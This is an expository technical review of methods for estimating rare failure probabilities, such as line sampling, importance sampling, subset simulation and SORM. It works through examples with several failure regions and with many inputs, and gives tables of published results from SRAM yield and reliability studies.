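On a flat surface every line gives Φ(−β), so one line is enough. In the running example, c is 3 + κu₁²/2, and the average is the same integral that gave the exact probabilities. Reaching a 5% error takes about 240 lines when κ = 1 and about 450 when κ = −0.2. If finding each crossing takes four runs, the totals are about 960 and 1,800 runs, less than half of what the design-point proposal needs.

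The direction does not have to be exact. Each line replaces a score of 0 or 1 with its average along the line, which cannot increase the variance, so N lines in any direction are at least as accurate as N plain Monte Carlo runs. But a poor direction loses much of the gain. For a flat surface at β = 3, lines that are 20 degrees off need about 855 repetitions instead of one. *Impact probability computation of Near-Earth Objects using Monte Carlo Line Sampling* (2019) also reports that the method performs best when the lines are orthogonal to the boundary. In that application, "failure" means that an asteroid hits the Earth, and a line can enter the impact region and leave it again, so the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the search locates both crossings.

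The same split into a normal coordinate and an independent remainder is useful for other integrals over the limit-state surface. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) uses it to calculate how the failure probability of structures in wind changes with the design.

### Memory cells

Chip designers have the same problem on a far larger scale. Processors keep data in static random-access memory (SRAM), which typically stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Manufacturing variations shift the threshold voltage at which each transistor switches, and some combinations of these shifts make the cell lose its data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *OpenYield* that each cell's failure probability must be at most 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ for 90% of one-megabit arrays to work. The share of chips that work is called the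 yield. Researchers in this field usually call the design point the "most probable failure point".

Dolecek, Qazi and colleagues (2008), in *Breaking the Simulation Barrier*, proposed importance sampling through norm minimisation for this problem. Their method uses the design-point proposal but finds its centre with a simpler search. They draw candidate shifts of the six threshold voltages at random, keep those near the boundary between working and failing cells, and choose one close to the origin. They then sample from a normal density centred there. Their main test estimates how often a cell loses its data when the supply voltage drops.

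| Supply voltage | Monte Carlo estimate | Runs | Importance sampling estimate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 mV | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 20,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 300 mV | 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 million | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 |
| 400 mV | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |

All the estimates have a relative error of about 10%, so the two methods agree. At 400 millivolts, Monte Carlo took two months and importance sampling took less than two hours. Dolecek and colleagues call this a 10,000-fold speed-up. Based on the number of runs, the speed-up is 4,000-fold, or about 2,000-fold if the 10,000 points used in the search are included.

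In the 400-millivolt case, sampling also corrects FORM on a real circuit. The chosen point is 4.78 from the origin, for which FORM would give 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, less than a third of the sampled probability. The likely reason is that the failure surface bends towards the origin. Another candidate point, 2.1 units from the chosen one, is only 4.83 from the origin, whereas on a flat surface it would be 5.23 away. Such bending would also help explain why the test used 10,000 runs when a flat surface would need about 540 for the same error.

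*Technique for Efficient Evaluation of SRAM Timing Failure* (Qazi, Tikekar and colleagues, 2012), a later paper from the same group, reports speed-ups of 650 times or more in estimating how often cells respond too slowly.

Shen and colleagues tested norm minimisation again on more realistic circuits, including whole arrays with their wiring and control electronics. In these tests, a failure is a write operation that takes too long.

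| Circuit | Inputs | Monte Carlo estimate (runs) | Norm minimisation estimate (runs) | Error reported by norm minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 18 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ (102,400) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ (12,450) | 1.7% |
| 3 × 2 array | 108 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ (130,000) | 2.7 × 10⁻³ (8,600) | 4.9% |
| 32 × 2 array | 1,152 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ (128,500) | 9.6 × 10⁻³ (5,540) | 4.9% |

The method still works for a single cell and takes an eighth of the runs. Its estimates for the arrays are about 13 and 44 times too high, although the reported error is only 5%.

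Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, saw a milder form of this on related circuits, where the error of norm minimisation rose from about 5% with 576 inputs to 67.8% with 1,152. They attribute the rise to the search, which no longer finds the right centre with so many inputs and so few failures among the samples.

A misplaced centre is unlikely to fully explain the larger errors, though. Wherever its centre is, a correctly weighted estimate equals p on average and is never negative, so the probability that it exceeds 44p is at most 1/44. A bad centre usually makes the estimate too low. Two large overestimates in a row suggest that something in the implementation also biased the estimates.

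Xing and colleagues replace the random search with a neural network pretrained to classify data from a few labelled examples. The network predicts which candidate points will fail, and the most promising ones determine the centre and shape of the proposal. In five tests with 108 to 1,152 inputs, the estimates were within 5.9% of the Monte Carlo values and took between 1,700 and 13,000 simulations.

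## What goes wrong when failure can happen in several ways?

Importance sampling corrects the errors of FORM only where its draws land. Many systems can fail in more than one way. For example, a retaining wall can slide or tip over, and a machine can resonate because its springs are too stiff or too soft. The failure region may then have separate parts, and a proposal centred at the design point may miss some of them without any sign in the standard error.

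### A second region just beyond the first

Take a system with one relevant input that fails when u₁ ≥ 3 or u₁ ≤ −3.2:

G(u) = min(3 − u₁, u₁ + 3.2).

The failure probability of the two regions together is Φ(−3) + Φ(−3.2) = 0.00135 + 0.00069 = 0.00204. The design point is at u₁ = 3. The other region starts only slightly farther from the origin, at a distance of 3.2, and accounts for about a third of the probability.

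FORM and SORM both give 0.00135. If the importance-sampling proposal has variance 1 and is centred at u₁ = 3, the weight is exp(4.5 − 3u₁). A draw reaches the second region only if it lands at least 6.2 standard deviations below the centre, which has probability Φ(−6.2) = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. An analyst who makes 1,350 runs will almost certainly see only failures above 3 and report about 0.00135 with a standard error of 5%, although the true value is ten standard errors away. With 10,000 runs the reported error shrinks to 1.8%, but the chance that any draw lands in the second region is still about 1 in 350,000.

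The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible experiments is correct, but only because one experiment in 350,000 includes a draw in the second region. Such a draw has a weight of at least exp(14.1), or 1.3 million. One among 10,000 draws raises the estimated probability to about 240 on average, far above the maximum possible value of 1.

The second moment reflects these rare disasters. The second region contributes

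∫ exp(4.5 − 3u₁) φ(u₁) du₁, from −∞ to −3.2, = e⁹ Φ(−0.2) ≈ 3,400,

while the region above 3 contributes 0.000008. For plain Monte Carlo the second moment is p itself, 0.00204, so the proposal has made it more than a million times larger. The analyst cannot see this, because the reported error comes from the same draws that missed the second region.

A mixture of two normal densities solves the problem. Half of the draws come from a density centred at 3 and half from one centred at −3.2, which gives the weight

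φ(u)/q(u) = 2 / [exp(3u₁ − 4.5) + exp(−3.2u₁ − 5.12)].

At u₁ = −3.2 the weight falls from 1.3 million to 0.012.

| Proposal | Second moment | Runs for 5% error | Typical result of 1,350 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.0020 | 196,000 | Two or three failures |
| All draws around 3 | 3,400 | 330 billion | 0.00135, reported error 5% |
| Half around 3, half around −3.2 | 0.000020 | 1,560 | 0.00204, reported error 5% |
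| 99% around 3, 1% around −3.2 | 0.00023 | 21,000 | 0.00204, reported error 20% |

Importance sampling with even a 1% share for the second region beats plain Monte Carlo by a factor of nine, so knowing that the region exists matters much more than choosing the shares well.

### How general is the problem?

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that proposals based on the most likely route to failure can perform very badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in some of their examples falls more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, and in others it rises or is infinite. The event can happen in more than one way in all of these examples, and the remedy is to give explicit weight to the less likely ways.

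Variance can rise as failure becomes rarer. In the two-region system, moving both boundaries outwards by a third, to 4 and −4.27, makes failure about 50 times rarer but increases the second moment from 3,400 to 3.5 million.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about the same set-up in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Failure occurs when a standard normal input is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the ratio M of the second moment to p² grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate settles at Φ(−γ), the probability of the first region alone, while the relative error calculated from the sample stays modest.

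The limit of 3 follows from the second moment of the missed region, e^(γ²) Φ(−(k − 1)γ). For k above 1, this is roughly exp(γ² − (k − 1)²γ²/2), and p² is roughly exp(−γ²). The ratio of the second moment to p² grows with γ only if (k − 1)² is less than 4, so a region more than three times as far away as the design point does not inflate the variance relative to p². If k is less than 1, the proposal is centred on the farther region, and the estimate misses most of the failure probability.

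### What a small sample actually estimates

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, studied suboptimal proposals with too few draws for the estimate to converge. They found that the estimate is then either zero or close to the probability of a smaller event, containing only the failures that this number of draws can reach. In the two-region system, the smaller event is u₁ ≥ 3 until the sample has billions of draws.

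According to Choi and Glynn, the required number of draws is about exp(D), where D is the relative entropy between the true distribution of failures, q*, and the proposal, q. This is the average of ln(q*/q) over failures. The result is for very rare events and can be misleading at ordinary probabilities. For the two-region system, D is 7.7, which suggests about 2,200 draws, but reaching the second region takes billions. The estimate is too low because two thirds of the failures are easy to reach and lower the average.

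Choi and Glynn also argue that variance is a poor basis for choosing between proposals. Plain Monte Carlo has far lower variance here than the one-sided proposal centred at 3. Yet with 1,350 runs, plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of about 60%, while the one-sided estimate is almost always about 34% too low. The one-sided estimate is typically closer to the truth up to about 4,300 runs. Choi and Glynn therefore propose comparing estimators at a given sample size by their logarithmic relative accuracy. For a safety decision, however, plain Monte Carlo has an advantage, because an estimate based on three failures is visibly uncertain.

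### Dominating points

Large deviation theory specifies which points a proposal must cover to keep the variance under control. In standard normal space, a set of failing points is a dominating set if every failing u satisfies

a · (u − a) ≥ 0

for at least one point a in the set, and if removing any point would break this property. Its members are the dominating points. Each one covers the half of space beyond the plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the origin. The design point always belongs to the set. The two-region system has two dominating points, 3 and −3.2.

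This condition is exactly what limits the weights. With a proposal centred at a, the weight is exp(−a·u + ‖a‖²/2). If a covers u, then a·u is at least ‖a‖², and the weight is at most exp(−‖a‖²/2). A mixture that gives equal shares to J dominating points multiplies this limit by at most J, so no failing draw can have a weight above

J exp(−β²/2).

For the two-region system this is 0.022. Arief, Bai and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the number of runs such a mixture needs grows only polynomially as failure becomes rarer.

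A convex failure region has only one dominating point, the design point, but a region whose surface bends towards the origin needs infinitely many. In the running example with κ = −0.2, the point (0, 3) covers everything with u₂ ≥ 3 but leaves failing points just below that line on either side. Covering those takes an infinite sequence of points that approach (0, 3). A failure region may therefore have no finite set of dominating points that covers it, even if there is only one way to fail.

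To find the design points, an analyst repeatedly minimises ‖u‖ over the failing points not yet covered and adds each result to the set. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming to do this for trained models.

### Does a proposal need every dominating point?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that the requirement to cover every dominating point can be needlessly strict. One of their examples has dominating points at 1 and −2. If we scale it so that the nearer point is at distance 3, the system fails when u₁ ≥ 3 or u₁ ≤ −6.

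The far region, below −6, contains less than a millionth of the failure probability, so omitting it does no harm. But with a proposal centred at 3, this region raises the second moment to e⁹ Φ(−3) = 10.9, and the usual formula then gives 2.4 billion as the number of runs needed for a 5% error. In practice 1,350 runs are enough, because the variance comes almost entirely from draws below −6, and each draw has only a 10⁻¹⁹ probability of landing there.

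Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency. It requires the estimate to be close to p with high probability, using a number of runs that does not grow exponentially as failure becomes rarer, and it does not use the variance. They prove that a proposal can meet this criterion with only the most significant dominating points, which for normal inputs are those closest to the origin. If several points tie for closest, the proposal must include them all.

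The proof assumes light-tailed inputs and a standard large-deviations setting. It also needs the limit on the number of runs, since a large enough sample would eventually include one of the disastrous draws. Bai and colleagues consider the older, variance-based criteria safer whenever an analyst can find all the dominating points. They intend theirs for problems where finding them all is infeasible, for example because there are many inputs.

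The theorem is also only a limiting result. In the system with boundaries at 3 and −3.2, the second point is farther away, so the theorem allows it to be left out, but doing so omits a third of the failure probability. If both boundaries move outwards in proportion, the omitted share shrinks towards zero, but it falls below 5% only when the nearer boundary is about 6.5 from the origin and p is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

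Distant failure regions can also matter if there are many of them. Suppose a system has 100 independent standard normal inputs and fails if any of them exceeds 4. Each region has a probability of only 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but their combined probability is about 0.0032, more than twice that of a single region at distance 3.

### Finding and combining several design points

A mixture requires the analyst to find the other regions first. Besides restarts and searches on spheres, engineers use a method from Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's 1998 paper *Multiple design points in first and second-order reliability*. Once a search has found a design point, the method adds a "bulge" to G around it, which makes that neighbourhood look safe, so the next search goes elsewhere.

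A suitable bulge around u* is

B(u) = s (r² − ‖u − u*‖²)² for ‖u − u*‖ < r, and zero elsewhere.

For the system with boundaries at 3 and −3.2, HLRF starting from the origin goes straight to 3. Adding the bulge with u* = 3, r = 3.3 and s = 0.1 raises the function at the origin to 3.36 and changes its slope from −1 to +1.27, so the first step leads to −2.65 and the second to −3.2. The bulge can change the direction of the first step only if its radius r is large enough to reach the origin.

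The bulge also creates a false boundary at 5.44, where the modified function is zero but the original G is −2.44. The analyst therefore has to check each new point against the original function. Kinnear and DiazDelaO note that this approach finds several regions efficiently but requires gradients. Like restarts, it cannot rule out further regions.

With several design points, FORM has to combine their probabilities. Engineers call a system that fails if any one of its parts fails a series system. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th way to fail, then

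max pᵢ ≤ p ≤ Σ pᵢ.

For the two-region system, the bounds are 0.00135 and 0.00204, and the upper one is exact because the regions do not overlap. If they overlap, the sum counts some failures twice. For example, if the second surface is a plane at distance 3.2 and its direction is at 60 degrees to that of the first, both failures occur together with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, and p is 0.00199. The narrower Ditlevsen bounds use these joint probabilities for pairs of failures. FORM computes a pair's joint probability from only the two distances and the angle between the directions, so it needs no further simulation runs.

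All these bounds cover only the ways to fail that the analyst has found. If the search stopped after the first region, the lower and upper bounds would both be 0.00135.

### Breitung's case against subset simulation

Subset simulation is a popular way to avoid the search for design points. It reaches a rare failure through a chain of easier events, defined by falling thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > 0:

p = P(G ≤ c₁) × P(G ≤ c₂, given G ≤ c₁) × … × P(G ≤ 0, given the last threshold).

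The method usually starts with plain Monte Carlo and sets c₁ so that 10% of the samples lie below it. Markov chains starting from those samples produce a new population below c₁, and the process repeats. A probability of one in a million takes about six levels, each with a few hundred or a few thousand runs.

Breitung argues that this logic is flawed, because the region with the lowest G at an early level need not lead to the most likely failure. His counterexample is the two-mode function described earlier in connection with the search for the design point:

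G = min(0.6 + 0.05w² − 0.1v, 5 + v).

Its failure regions begin at v = 6 and at v = −5, which is closer to the origin. In the original coordinates, these points are (4.24, 4.24) and (−3.54, −3.54). The preprint gives (√6, √6) and (−√4, −√4), which do not match its own formulas because G is positive at both.

Breitung ran the method with 500 initial samples and a level probability of 10%, and it converged to the farther region. The formulas show that it goes wrong at the first threshold. About 10% of all inputs have G ≤ 0.5, so this threshold is close to 0.5. Nearly all of these inputs are on the side of the farther region. On the other side, G ≤ 0.5 requires v ≤ −4.5, which has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance that at least one of the 500 samples lies there is about 1 in 590. After that, a chain would have to jump across a wide gap to reach the closer region.

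The true failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it in the closer region. The farther region has a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a run that finds only that region underestimates the total by a factor of nearly 800.

The outcome also depends on how the engineer writes G. Multiplying the first expression by ten leaves the failure region unchanged but gives

G = min(6 + 0.5w² − v, 5 + v).

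The closer region now has the lower values from the start, so subset simulation would move towards it. The method therefore lacks the invariance that Hasofer and Lind achieved for β. An engineer can rescale the expressions only if they are known separately, and a large simulation may not provide them.

Breitung concludes that nobody should use subset simulation unless the geometry is simple enough to show that no minimum is missing. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a constructed example, but tests by other researchers confirm the weakness.

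### Methods that keep several regions in view

Those tests use a piecewise linear function G of two inputs. It has one failure region at u₁ ≥ 4, with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and another at u₂ ≥ 5, with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Near the origin, G falls faster towards the second region, so samplers that follow low values of G tend to miss the first, which holds 99% of the failure probability.

In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) divide the space around the origin into bins, each containing a range of directions. Each bin has its own falling thresholds, so a steep drop of G in one direction does not leave the other bins without samples. The next table gives the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from the root-mean-square error of its logarithm over 10,000 repetitions.

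| Samples per level | Runs per estimate | Standard subset simulation | Directional, regions in separate bins | Directional, badly chosen bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,500 to 5,100 | 78 | 3.2 | 76 |
| 4,000 | 29,000 to 40,000 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

The average of the standard estimates with 500 samples per level was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, even though most of the individual estimates were far too low. In the last column, the main region shared a bin with half of the other one, which removed the benefit. Bins work well if an engineer has some idea of where the failures lie. For cases where the engineer does not, Kanjilal and Bect suggest detecting separate groups of samples and splitting the bins to match, but they leave this for future work.

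Another test used a function with four equally likely failure regions, where failure requires |u₁u₂| ≥ 12. Standard subset simulation did not reach all four, yet its estimates were slightly more accurate than those of the directional method, which had to spread the same number of samples over more thresholds. The directional method is still useful in such a case because it shows the engineer every way the system can fail.

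Adaptive importance sampling can also miss failure regions. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) point out that a single proposal can concentrate on one region and leave the others poorly sampled if it keeps moving towards its best sample. They adapt a set of proposals instead.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO borrow a technique from evolutionary optimisation, where a "niche" is the neighbourhood of one local optimum. Their niching importance sampling starts with short chains that each look for a failure. To decide whether two points x and y belong to the same niche, it evaluates G halfway between them. With G positive for safe inputs, they count as separate if

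G((x + y)/2) > max(G(x), G(y)).

The midpoint of the failing points 3 and −3.2 is −0.1, where G is 3.1, so the test separates them. Later chains reject any point in a niche that an earlier chain has explored. The method then runs longer chains from every failure point found, fits a mixture to their samples and uses that mixture as the proposal.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared the method with sequential importance sampling, which moves a population of samples towards failure in stages, and with improved cross-entropy, which refits its proposal distribution at every stage. The table shows the average estimate over 100 repetitions, with the coefficient of variation in brackets. The 100-input problems replace each input of a two-input problem with a scaled sum of 50 new inputs, which leaves the failure probability unchanged.

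| Problem | Reference | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear, 2 inputs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| Piecewise linear, 100 inputs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| Two masses on springs, 100 inputs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ (310%) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ (6%) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (12%) |
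| Vehicle suspension, 3 inputs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (25%) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (4%) |

On the first problem, the niching method took about 1,400 runs, compared with 12,500 and 20,900 for the other two. The cross-entropy estimate in the second row is close to the probability of the farther region alone. In the third row, the cross-entropy estimates agreed with each other to within about 6%, but their average was only a third of the reference value, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error.

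By default, the niching method stops after finding about ten initial failures, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO say that it will almost certainly underestimate p if there are more important niches than that limit allows. If there is only one important niche, the exploration is wasted. On a financial problem with 252 inputs and one such niche, the method took 35,600 runs, compared with 23,300 for improved cross-entropy at nearly the same accuracy.

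### An upper bound instead of an estimate

None of these methods guarantees that it has found every region. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, obtain a guarantee by calculating an upper bound on p instead of an exact estimate. Their method, Deep-PrAE, has four steps.

1. Run the simulation on a first set of inputs and label each one safe or failing.
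2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then enlarge its predicted failure region until it contains every input that could possibly fail.
3. Find all the dominating points of the enlarged region.
4. Estimate the probability of the enlarged region by importance sampling, with a mixture centred at those points.

The enlarged region contains the true one, so its probability is at least p. The last step needs no further simulation runs because the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. If the network is poor, the bound is loose but still valid. Because the result has sampling error, the formal guarantee is that it falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ, for chosen ε and δ.

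Deep-PrAE makes the second step possible by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, any input at least as large in every coordinate also fails. In the basic version, all coordinates are positive and larger values are more extreme. If (2, 1) is safe, then every point in the rectangle between the origin and (2, 1) must be safe. Each known safe point gives such a rectangle. The union of these rectangles must also be safe, and the method treats everything outside it as a possible failure.

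This assumption is plausible for a car that follows another, where harder braking ahead is always more dangerous, but many other systems violate it. The running example with κ = 0.2 does, because (0, 3) fails and (1, 3) is safe. So does a machine that resonates only in a narrow band of speeds. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the input distribution (a normal distribution in the original version) and that the third step finds every dominating point of the enlarged region.

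Using the region outside the rectangles directly, without the neural network, would give far too many dominating points, because the region's jagged boundary has so many corners. In a test with two inputs, it had 64 dominating points, compared with two for the network's smoother region. In a driving test with 15 inputs, which described how a human driver ahead accelerates and brakes over a minute, it had 5,644, compared with 42 for the network's region.

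The two-input test covered probabilities down to about 10⁻²⁴, and Deep-PrAE's bounds always contained the true value. A cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, with a reported error below 5% in most cases. The driving test is weaker evidence because plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes and there was no known probability to check the bound against.

Arief, Cen and colleagues could make that check in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. They added random noise to 1,024-pixel images of traffic signs and estimated how often a classifier misread them. At two noise levels, Deep-PrAE's bound was 10 and 14 times the Monte Carlo rate. The bound was conservative, but the theorem no longer guaranteed this because they used only the first 100 dominating points, which took 72 hours to find, from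 a much larger set.

A bound this loose is of little use for choosing between classifiers with similar error rates, so they also scored the draws with the real classifier instead of the network's enlarged region. The estimates were then 0.91 and 1.02 times the Monte Carlo rate. At the lower noise level, reaching a 10% error took 419,000 samples, compared with 18.2 million for plain Monte Carlo. But scoring with the real classifier removes the upper bound, so a missed region can again make the estimate too low without any warning.

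## Do these methods survive in high dimensions?

The largest memory circuits had 1,152 inputs, and a simulation driven by random noise can have millions. With that many inputs, almost no failures happen near the design point, which is a reason to question methods that start there.

### A thin shell at radius √n

The squared distance ‖u‖² of a random sample from the origin is a sum of n independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). The distance is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large n is. With 100 inputs, 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the origin. With 1,000 inputs, the range is 30.2 to 33.0.

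The density is still highest at the origin, but very little volume lies near it. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r^(n−1), so the probability in the shell is proportional to r^(n−1) exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √(n − 1). Vořechovský writes that Katafygiotis and Zuev named the shell around this radius the "Important Ring".

With a flat limit-state surface at β = 3 and 100 inputs, a typical failing sample has a coordinate of about 3.3 along α, the direction of the design point. Failure does not constrain the other 99 coordinates, which add about 99 to the squared distance, so the sample is about 10.5 from the origin and 10 from the design point. The density there is nearly 10²² times lower than at the design point.

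This does not harm FORM, which is exact on a flat surface for any number of inputs. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* also concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems.

### Failure outside a sphere

The coordinates perpendicular to the design-point direction affect the failure probability if the limit-state surface is curved. Suppose the system fails whenever ‖u‖ ≥ 3. Every point on the sphere of radius 3 is then a design point, and FORM gives Φ(−3) at any of them.

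| Inputs | FORM | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00135 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00135 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.00135 | 0.532 |
| 20 | 0.00135 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.00135 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |

With 100 inputs the system almost always fails, so estimating its failure probability doesn't require a rare-event method. But FORM's error is just as bad when failure is rare. With 100 inputs and the sphere's radius set to about 12.2, the true failure probability is 0.00135, while FORM gives a probability on the order of 10⁻³⁴.

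SORM at least fails visibly, because the sphere's curvature is −1/β in every direction and Breitung's formula divides by zero at that value.

### How wide should the proposal be?

Importance sampling has its own difficulty with many inputs, even though it does not assume a flat surface. Au and Beck (2002) found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that proposals centred at design points remain usable if their covariance matrix stays close to the identity matrix, with a variance of about 1 in every direction and almost no correlation.

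The reason is a small cost that multiplies. Let v be an irrelevant input, one that does not affect G, and suppose the proposal draws it with standard deviation s instead of 1. Its contribution to the second moment is

∫ φ(v)²/q(v) dv = (s/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−v²(1 − 1/(2s²))) dv = s²/√(2s² − 1).

This equals 1 for s = 1 and exceeds 1 for any other value. It is infinite when s is 1/√2 or less. It is only 1.05 at s = 1.2, but every irrelevant input contributes the same factor. The next table assumes a flat surface at β = 3 and a standard deviation of 1 along α.

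| s | Factor, 100 irrelevant inputs | Runs for 5% error | Factor, 1,000 irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17 | 29,300 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 1 | 1,350 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 7,700 | 4.4 × 10⁶ |
| 1.2 | 134 | 236,000 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 296,000 runs for the same accuracy, so with 100 irrelevant inputs, s = 1.2 already removes most of the benefit. Widening the proposal in every direction to guard against missed failure regions will make the estimate much worse. For s close to 1, the factor is roughly exp(2n(s − 1)²), so the tolerable error in s shrinks as 1/√n, from about 10% for 100 inputs to 1% for 10,000.

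Au and Beck also found that proposals built from random pre-samples, which first collect failing points and then sample around them, generally do not work in high dimensions. A randomly found failing point has ordinary random values in its irrelevant coordinates. Centring the proposal there shifts it by some c in those directions, which multiplies the second moment by exp(‖c‖²). With 99 irrelevant inputs, ‖c‖² is about 99 and the factor is about 10⁴³.

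The design point is a good centre for importance sampling because, unlike a typical failure, its irrelevant coordinates are all zero, which is their average over all failures. On the flat surface at β = 3, the average failing point is only 0.28 beyond the design point.

### The case against the design point

On strongly nonlinear surfaces, the average failure can lie far from the design point. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, question the significance of the design point for such surfaces. They conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal density is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems with many inputs. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, conclude more mildly that approximate methods may not always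 suit high-dimensional nonlinear problems and that advanced simulation methods seem more appropriate, although even simulation may not be applicable in some extreme cases. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) had already warned that procedures which perform well with few inputs may become impractical with many.

A parabolic surface with 1,000 inputs illustrates the problem. The surface lies at distance 3 + ½Σκⱼvⱼ² along α, where v contains the 999 coordinates perpendicular to α, so β is 3 in every row below.

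| Curvatures | Sum of curvatures | FORM | Breitung's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 in one direction, otherwise zero | 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 in all 999 directions | 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 in all 999 directions | 10 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second row adds 998 irrelevant inputs to the running example, and the results do not change. In the last row, the surface looks almost flat in any one direction, yet FORM's estimate is nearly 500 billion times too high and Breitung's is nearly 200,000 times too high. For a typical sample, ‖v‖² is close to 999, so the surface is about 8 units away rather than 3. Breitung's derivation assumed that only a thin layer just beyond distance β matters, but here the failures lie far outside it.

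Importance sampling at the design point does badly here too. Only about one draw in 1.9 million lands in the failure region, and a 5% error would take more than a billion runs. The direction of the design point is still right in this example, so a proposal centred 7.6 units along α would need only about 49,000 runs. But the analyst has to know the sum of the curvatures to choose that distance, and on a less regular surface the right direction may change as well.

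Sharp corners cause similar trouble. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study a system that fails only if every input exceeds a threshold b. The design point is the corner where all inputs equal b, and half of the draws exceed the threshold in any one coordinate, so only one draw in 2ⁿ fails. M, the second moment divided by p², is the product of the values for the separate inputs:

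M = [e^(b²) Φ(−2b)/Φ(−b)²]ⁿ.

For b = 1, the bracket is 2.46. With ten inputs, M is about 8,000 and reaching a 5% error takes 3.2 million runs. With 20 inputs, it takes 26 billion runs. FORM estimates the ten-input system's failure probability as 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, but the true value is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.

For any fixed number of inputs n, this proposal still meets the usual efficiency standard, because M grows only polynomially with b. But M grows roughly as (1.25b)ⁿ, so meeting the standard does little to guarantee efficiency when n is large.

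### Noise as the input

Schorlepp and Grafke, by contrast, argue that SORM can work for an important class of high-dimensional, nonlinear problems, those involving systems driven by random noise over time. They say reliability engineers commonly consider SORM hopeless for high-dimensional, nonlinear problems because it is inaccurate and takes too much computation.

A stochastic differential equation describes a system of this kind:

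dX = b(X) dt + √ε σ dW.

The function b gives the direction in which the state X would move without noise, dW is a series of independent random kicks, σ determines how the kicks act on the state, and ε sets their strength. A computer solves the equation in small time steps, drawing new standard normal inputs at each one. Failure means that a quantity, such as a concentration, exceeds a limit at the final time. The design point is then the most likely whole history of noise that leads to failure.

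Halving the time step doubles the number of inputs, but the physical system stays the same. The extra inputs describe finer detail in the noise, which the system mostly averages out. A good method should therefore need about as many solutions of the equation with 10,000 time steps as with 1,000. Schorlepp and Grafke call such a method scalable.

To achieve this, they treat the curvature as an operator, the limit of the matrix of second derivatives as the time step goes to zero. An operator of this kind turns one noise history into another. Its eigenvalues μᵢ correspond to −βκᵢ, so Breitung's correction becomes

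∏ (1 − μᵢ)^(−1/2),

with infinitely many factors. If σ is constant, the absolute values of the eigenvalues have a finite sum. The product then converges, and the largest eigenvalues are enough to approximate it. In the examples a few hundred were typically sufficient.

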